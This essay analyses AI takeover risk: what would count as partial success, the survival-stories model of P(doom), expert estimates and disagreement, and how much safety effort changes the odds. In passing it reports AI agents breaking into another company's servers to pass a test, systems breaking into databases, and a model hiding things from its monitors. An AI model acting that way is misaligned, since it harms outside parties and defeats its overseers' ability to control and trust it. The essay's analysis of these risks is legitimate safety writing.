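People can lose relative power and still get richer. If the economy grew a thousandfold while people's share of it fell from 100% to 1%, they would be ten times as rich. But when aristocrats lost power, they lost it to other humans, who needed the same food and air and whose laws protected everyone. AI systems might not need a breathable atmosphere. Judging the outcome impartially would also require knowing whether the AI systems that replaced people had lives worth caring about, which nobody knows.

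### Would any of this be a win?

Christiano thinks a takeover would be terrible even if nobody died, because it would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". His view fits the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. Nesov's comfortable future would therefore qualify. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, treats extinction as one example of permanent disempowerment. Cappelen and colleagues, however, don't count loss of control alone as an existential risk.

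People who care mainly about those now alive may see things very differently. If AI systems cured diseases, kept the peace and left families alone, many people would think that far better than death, and perhaps better than their present lives. Soares says he focuses on what happens to the rest of the universe, and that whether people get a small reserve matters relatively little. A commenter replied that most people care much more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed. Soares suspected that most people would change their minds if they thought about it more.

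The difference can affect which plan a person should support. In an invented example, one plan offers a 30% chance of full success, a 40% chance of comfortable AI rule and a 30% chance of extinction. A second plan offers 35%, 15% and 50%, respectively. If full success is worth 100 and extinction 0, someone who values comfortable AI rule at 80 should score the first plan at 62 and the second at 47. Someone who values it at 1 should score them at about 30 and 35, and so prefer the second plan despite its higher chance of extinction.

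Greenblatt doubts that people often face such a choice and thinks moderate disagreements about how many would die should rarely change what anyone does. A takeover is worth preventing either way. The choice would become more pressing if a takeover were already likely and people had to decide whether to fight it to the end or negotiate.

The two ways of judging can also lead to opposite conclusions. Nesov says a stingy AI system might let everybody die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, when people would be less of an obstacle. That would preserve a future for humanity but would not save the people alive today.

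### What people would have to keep

A partial win should leave people with some powers that don't depend on an AI system's permission. The most important is the power to correct mistakes, because people who have it can win back much of what they have lost. They would need a legal right to switch AI off, as well as the skills and equipment to manage without it for a while. A country could test this by running its hospitals, power grid and army without AI for one week a year. If it didn't dare to run the test, it would already have lost some of its control.

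They would also need a secure share of resources that grew with the economy. If the economy doubled every year, a fixed income that bought 1% of its output would buy only about a thousandth of 1% after ten years. People who owned 1% of the economy would see their wealth grow with it, but they might still be far less powerful than the owners of the other 99%, so ownership would protect them only if somebody enforced it.

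Political voice would help them enforce it. People would need to be able to choose and organise against those who set the rules for AI, and to get information that the AI systems and their owners didn't control. They can lose this voice to other people as well as to machines. In November 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected a "handover" of society to AI and called for a future in which all humans have more agency. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, replied that Wang offered no alternative, and that the obvious one, an immediate stop, would take power from industry leaders. If a few executives commanded perfectly obedient AI systems, there would be no AI takeover, but most people would have no more say than they would in a refuge.

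Finally, people would have to be able to refuse changes to their own bodies and minds. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI system scans someone's brain or alters their personality against their will, but not if they agree. Agreement would mean little without a real option to refuse, for example if people could keep a home or a vote only by letting a machine alter their minds.

A wildlife refuge fails all of these tests. Tolerant AI rule might give people wealth and private freedom, but they could not keep either if the AI systems withdrew them, so it is better called a merciful defeat. Human control with heavy dependence on AI could be a partial success, provided that people could still use their control without seriously harming themselves. Even a period of AI rule might turn out well if the systems later gave power back, but people would have no way to make them do so.

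## How should one judge a claim that humanity has a fighting chance?

Someone who says humanity has a fighting chance is usually making three claims. The first is that success is reasonably possible, whether that means full alignment or an outcome in which people keep real power over their future. The second is that effort can make success more likely. The third is that the effort the speaker recommends, such as alignment research or a campaign for a treaty, would do more good than the alternatives. People often defend one of these claims with evidence for another.

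Success could be likely even if further effort added little, as Garriga-Alonso thinks is true of speculative alignment work. Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* argues that people have a nontrivial chance of avoiding a takeover even if the AI safety field stops growing. This supports the claim that success is possible, but on its own it might suggest that further effort is unnecessary. To show that effort is worthwhile, Karnofsky also needs his separate point that each extra precaution improves the odds.

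Effort could also matter even if some kinds of it do harm. Casper, for instance, considers alignment solvable in practice but would halt research on scalable oversight. He can agree that humanity has a good chance and still deny that oversight research improves it.

An effort can be the best one available even if humanity is doomed. If every route to survival will fail, delaying the disaster by five years is better than delaying it by one. The best effort may not even improve anything, if all the alternatives would make matters worse. An effort can also double the chance of success from one in a million to two in a million, but few people would call that a fighting chance.

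### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues offer a method for estimating how likely humanity is to survive. They describe four survival stories:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody manages to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would lead to such AI.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
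- Oversight: some of these systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, and is destroyed only if all four land tails. The chance of destruction, or P(doom), is therefore the product of four chances of failure:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau of either kind) × P(oversight fails | everything else has failed)

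The vertical bar means "given that". The table shows what the formula gives for different beliefs:

| Chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail | P(doom) |
|---|---|
| 10% for every story | 66% |
| 50% for every story | 6.25% |
| 90% for every story | 0.01% |
| Technical plateau 10%, ban 20%, alignment 50%, oversight 40% | 21.6% |
| Technical plateau 5%, ban 30%, alignment 20%, oversight 10% | 47.9% |

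Disagreements about individual stories grow quickly when one multiplies the probabilities. The pessimist in the first row thinks failure is nine times as likely at each stage as the optimist in the third row does, so their estimates of doom differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly write that the optimist considers *survival* 6,561 times as likely. The optimist puts survival at 99.99% and the pessimist at 34%, a ratio of about three.

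"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the chance of doom is significant, at least roughly 5%. Someone who thinks there is at most an 80% chance that a plateau will save humanity must leave at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will exist. To keep the overall risk below 5%, they would need to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would then work. This is a useful challenge to people who dismiss the danger without saying which survival story they believe. But the 5% depends on how strong the case against each story is. Someone who gave the plateaus a 90% chance of saving humanity, and alignment or oversight a 60% chance of working if they didn't, would put the risk at 4%.

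The result also depends on how many survival stories one lists. If a person with 50% in every row added a fifth story, "something else saves us", at 50%, their P(doom) would fall from about 6% to 3% although they had learned nothing new. Adding steps to the argument for disaster also makes disaster look less likely. A person who gives four pessimistic premises 80% each gets a 41% chance of disaster. If the same person gets 6% by multiplying the chances that each survival story fails, they should recheck at least one of the two sets of guesses.

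### When the stories fail together

The formula uses the probability that each story succeeds *after the earlier ones have failed*. If the same thing could ruin several stories, doom can look far too unlikely when one takes the easier route of estimating the chances of a ban and of alignment separately, then multiplying the chances that each fails.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the easy one, AI improves slowly, governments cooperate, and each story has a 90% chance of success. In the hard one, AI improves quickly, countries race, and each story has a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world they live in should give each story a 50% chance, and careless multiplication then gives 6.25%. But the real risk is the average of the risks in the two worlds:

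½ × 0.1⁴ + ½ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 33%

The careless answer is too low because each failure is evidence that we are in the hard world. If the technical plateau fails, the chance that we are in the hard world rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance of a successful ban falls to 18%. If the ban also fails, alignment has an 11% chance, and if that fails, oversight has a 10% chance. Putting 50%, 18%, 11% and 10% into the formula gives the right answer, so Cappelen and colleagues' method is sound. But it is hard to use well, because people have to imagine how confident they would be in human oversight after a plateau, a ban and alignment had all failed.

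The failure of one story could also make the next more likely to come true. For instance, if AI became powerful sooner than people expected, frightened voters might demand a ban. Anyone who multiplies these probabilities has to decide which effect is larger.

An AI safety plan's chance of success depends partly on whether its parts would fail together. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* calls Google's April 2025 safety plan the best among the leading AI companies' plans, but lists eight conditions that must all hold for it to work. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the plan would have only a 43% chance of working. If all eight held or failed together, its chance would rise to 90%. The essay recommends plans with several ways to succeed, such as one that works if an early AI system is aligned *or* if its misalignment is easy to spot. A common cause of failure has the opposite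 effect on these plans, making them less likely to work, so their backups need to be different from each other.

### The published reply

In *Defending Alignment*, a published reply to Cappelen and colleagues, Svarc accepts the division into four stories but argues that they have not seriously damaged the alignment story. He examines four reasons they give for doubting it.

The first is that companies will build AI systems whose goals conflict with some people's interests. Svarc replies that countries also have long-term goals and favour some people over others. We expect countries to come into conflict, but that alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Showing that would require explaining how a conflict would lead to destruction, for example by describing nuclear weapons and the people who control them.

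The second is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek it. Svarc accepts this but says it doesn't establish how much power a system would seek. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but he doesn't have to spend his life pursuing more. To predict catastrophe, Cappelen and colleagues would have to show that for a wide range of goals, seeking power is a system's best option even if doing so destroys humanity.

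The third is that current alignment methods have a poor record. Cappelen and colleagues cite DeepMind's list of alignment failures and a paper on models that learn the wrong goal. Svarc points out that the paper's researchers designed many of their examples to produce such failures, and warned that the examples are little evidence of how often this happens in practice. In one example, a model just asks the user an unnecessary question before doing some algebra. Cappelen and colleagues use DeepMind's list to criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback, but half the failures on it are older than that technique.

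The fourth is that companies will avoid building AI that is indifferent to people, because it would be of little use to them. Svarc replies that companies have an even stronger reason to avoid building AI that wants to destroy people.

These are good criticisms of the paper, and they could change the estimate a lot. If someone who gave every story 50% raised alignment to 90%, their P(doom) would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%. But Svarc mostly shows that an argument for pessimism has gaps, and he makes no claim about what goals future systems will have, so a person who gives alignment 90% needs other reasons. The later attack on Hugging Face is a better example than the algebra problem, because the agents broke into another company's servers to help them pass a test. It supports the idea that AI systems will seek power when it is useful, but it is much weaker evidence for the stronger idea Svarc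 says his opponents need.

### What each probability assumes

Estimates of P(doom) can be hard to compare because they concern different outcomes or depend on different assumptions about what people will do, yet people often quote them as if they answered the same question. Disagreement is clearer when the estimates are extreme. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

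*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) states its assumptions unusually clearly. Plan A, which is separate from the *AI 2040* plan of the same name, involves strong international cooperation and ten years of heavy investment in safety. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. Plan E involves almost no dedicated safety effort. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

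| Source of the estimate | Probability | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% within a year, 15% within three | Catastrophic loss of control | None; an overall estimate |
| Greenblatt | 7% | AI takeover | Strong international cooperation and a long delay |
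| Greenblatt | 75% | AI takeover | Almost no dedicated effort |
| David Dalrymple | 5–8% | Human extinction | No further progress on alignment |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None; an overall estimate |
| AI Impacts survey | Above 10%, according to about 40% of respondents | Catastrophic outcomes | None; overall estimates |

Greenblatt gives 7% for a world that tries very hard, while Dalrymple gives a similar 5–8% for one that makes no more progress. Greenblatt's figure is also for AI takeover rather than extinction, which is what Dalrymple estimates. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction, so his figures imply an extinction risk of about 2% with strong cooperation and 19% with almost no effort. If the 19% is the closest match to Dalrymple's condition, they still disagree, but by much less than Dalrymple's 5–8% and Greenblatt's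 75% takeover risk with almost no effort suggest.

Amodei's figure, which Transformer reports, could cover many outcomes besides extinction. The AI Impacts figure comes from a survey of thousands of researchers who had published at AI conferences. Field reports it as a sign of concern, but it also means about 60% of respondents put the risk at 10% or lower.

The September figures for Christiano come from Infobae, which attributes them to Gizmodo and adds that he called them personal judgements. They are compatible with his later coin-flip estimate, which applies only if developers go as fast as possible. For example, if that path had a 20% chance of being taken and a 50% risk, and slower paths had a 5% risk, the overall risk would be 14%.

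The time span matters too. If the risk were 4% every year, it would add up to about 12% over three years. A total of 15% means that the risk rises from 4% in the first year to nearly 6% in each of the next two. Cappelen and colleagues' estimates cover a few thousand years. A person could reasonably put the risk at 1% over the next three years and 50% over the next few thousand.

Words can also imply a number. Christiano told his audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so he seems to have meant a lifetime risk above that, unless he also expected medicine to improve greatly. He also accepted that someone else might say 10%, 50% or 90%, so his numbers are best read as showing how worried he is and what he thinks would help.

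### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics, to learn what explains these differences. He found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expect it to develop drives for self-preservation.

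Two people could both say that humanity will probably be fine, and put P(doom) at 5%, for very different reasons. One may think AI will remain a tool, while the other expects a huge safety effort to succeed. The first has little reason to join that effort, but the second would become much more worried if it stopped. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about their stories of how humanity survives. A technical plateau requires very little of anyone, whereas oversight would require heavy investment in tools for catching misaligned systems.

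Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Only 21% of his respondents said they knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. Among those who said they knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

Differences in knowledge may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field gave his respondents short articles, some of which argued that AI was dangerous, and their opinions barely changed. A few pages may be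 too little to teach anyone the subject, but this result doesn't suggest that explaining the ideas to sceptics would change their minds. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

Respondents agreed more on whether to act. Some 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% said that people overstate those risks. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which is reasonable because a risk can be overstated and still be worth reducing.

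### How likely success is and how much effort adds

A high chance of success and a large effect from effort are different things. If V is the value of success, then the expected value of an effort is:

V × (chance of success with the effort − chance of success without it)

Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds as much value as raising it from 50% to 51%. Either is equivalent to saving 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. The gain is this large even if the improvement from 1% seems futile, because humanity will almost certainly fail anyway, or the improvement from 50% seems unnecessary.

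Yudkowsky suggested a different measure in 2022, in a post that announced, partly as an April Fools' joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". As *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* explains, he proposed that people stop aiming for humanity to survive and aim to raise its log-odds of survival. The *odds* are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number:

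log-odds = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

With this measure, doubling the odds always adds one point, which Yudkowsky calls a bit. Raising the probability from 1% to 2% adds about 1.01 bits, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds about 0.06. The first improvement scores more than 17 times as high, although both save the same number of people on average.

The measure does no harm when a person compares plans from the same starting point, because a higher chance of survival always means higher log-odds. It can mislead someone who adds up scores from different situations. Suppose a researcher thinks humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. One project would raise the 1% to 2% and do nothing in the easier case. Another would raise the 50% to 60% and do nothing in the harder case. The second project adds ten times as much to humanity's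 overall chance, but the first scores higher in log-odds (1.01 bits versus 0.58).

Log-odds are more useful for thinking about how much a given amount of work might achieve. If a piece of research doubled the odds whatever the starting point, it would raise a 1% chance to 2% but a 50% chance to 67%, saving about 17 times as many people in expectation in the second case. An extreme pessimist can still have good reason to work on the problem, but should expect less from it than someone who thinks the outcome is evenly balanced. An extreme optimist should also expect less, since doubling the odds from a 99% chance adds only half a percentage point. Nobody knows whether research affects the odds in this way, though it is plausible that effort matters most when the outcome is close.

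Greenblatt's estimates of the risk range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, which implies that effort could make an enormous difference if the whole world changed course. But few people can choose how much political will there is, so the range doesn't tell an individual what to do. His analysis suggests concentrating on Plans C and D, in which companies do most of the work with little help from governments. For example, a campaign that raised the chance of moving from Plan E to Plan A by one percentage point would cut the total risk by 0.68 points. If there were a 50% chance of ending up in Plan C or D, preparation that made those plans four points safer would cut the total risk by two points. If the campaign were more effective or the preparation less useful, the campaign could be the better choice.

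### Hope, despair and motive

Optimists and pessimists can each accuse the other side of believing what suits it. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* says that people who think humanity is probably doomed often use hope as a trick to keep working, by changing their beliefs about whether they can make survival likely. Employees of AI companies also have money and careers that depend on the danger being manageable. On the other side, Infobae reports Gizmodo's observation that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to leave the matter there. Despair can also be convenient, because people who are certain of failure don't have to try anything difficult.

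These motives don't show whether a belief is true, but they are reasons to give less weight to a person's confidence and more to evidence that others can check. A change of mind is also reassuring when the person loses something by it. Garriga-Alonso gave up his job in AI safety when he became an optimist, though someone tired of the job might have found optimism convenient.

Changes of mind are most useful to others when the person explains them. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) explains why his estimate rose from 3.38% in just over a year. Nobody can estimate the probability of doom to two decimal places, but the change is large, multiplying the odds by about six. If it came entirely from new evidence, that evidence would have to be about six times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that isn't. Robins raised his estimate partly because he is now less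 confident that more intelligent systems will also be morally better. More capable AI systems have kept doing things that they admit are wrong, such as breaking into other organisations' databases. He calls this evidence fairly weak, and says his views on morality have also shifted for other reasons. A reader who never expected greater intelligence to make systems morally better should raise their estimate by less than he did.

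Motivation also matters, since people who give up achieve nothing. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, by the pseudonymous writer landfish, accepts Yudkowsky's goal of raising the log-odds but objects to the slogan "dying with dignity" because it makes most people think of terminally ill patients who have accepted death. It also mentions a leading alignment researcher who lost some motivation after hearing Yudkowsky repeatedly insist that every plan would fail.

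Landfish prefers the phrase "playing to your outs", which comes from card games. An "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. A good player who is losing badly plans every move so as to win if that card turns up, without pretending that it's likely to. For AI, this might mean spending most of one's time looking for outs, such as better alignment methods or policies that would give people more time. Thinking this way allows somebody to stay hopeful without raising their estimate of the chance of success.

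### Long shots

Several readers of the essay thought the comparison was dangerous, because card players know what is in the deck, while nobody has a full list of the ways humanity might survive. People who wrongly think that one desperate plan is the only hope may ruin chances they haven't noticed. One reader pointed out that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves alignment, so even a few people who take extreme measures could do more harm than many sensible people do good. Landfish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That is not very reassuring, since the cult still killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

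Another danger is assuming too many lucky breaks. A researcher whose method will work only if development slows down might assume that it will slow down, that governments will adopt the method, and that companies will pay for it. If each assumption independently has a 20% chance of being true, there is a 0.8% chance that all three are. Landfish thinks it is fair to work on one necessary part of a larger plan even if the other parts may never happen. That seems right, as long as the person accounts for that risk when estimating how much good the work will do.

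Small probabilities are especially hard to handle when the stakes are this large. If a scheme has a one-in-100,000 chance of saving everyone, it saves 80,000 people on average, which sounds better than almost anything else a person could do. But if it also has a one-in-50,000 chance of destroying a world that would otherwise have survived, it kills 160,000 people on average, twice as many as it saves. No one can tell such tiny probabilities apart by guessing, so this kind of calculation can justify almost any scheme or its opposite.

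Some small effects still deserve attention. If 10,000 researchers together raised humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, each would contribute one part in a million on average, which is equivalent to saving 8,000 people. Outsiders can also check whether the field as a whole produces methods that work, finds faults that companies fix or changes what governments do, whereas a lone scheme with a tiny chance of success usually offers nothing comparable to check.

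### Tests for a fighting-chance claim

Anyone who says that humanity has a fighting chance, or that it doesn't, should be able to answer six questions:

1. What outcome do they mean? A person who counts comfortable life under AI rule as success will give a higher number than one who requires human control.
2. Over what period? Surviving until 2030 and surviving for a thousand years are very different achievements.
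3. On what condition? The estimate might assume a race, a treaty or no more alignment research, and they should say how likely they think that condition is.
4. How much would the effort change the chance of success, compared with the best other use of the same people and money?
5. What are the side effects? Safety research might also speed up AI or encourage companies to build more of it, and a badly designed pause might make a later race faster.
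6. What evidence would change the estimate, and by how much? Someone who expects good behaviour to carry over to stronger models could say in advance how much confidence they would lose if the next model hid more from its monitors. Someone who expects it to break down could say what result would make them more hopeful.
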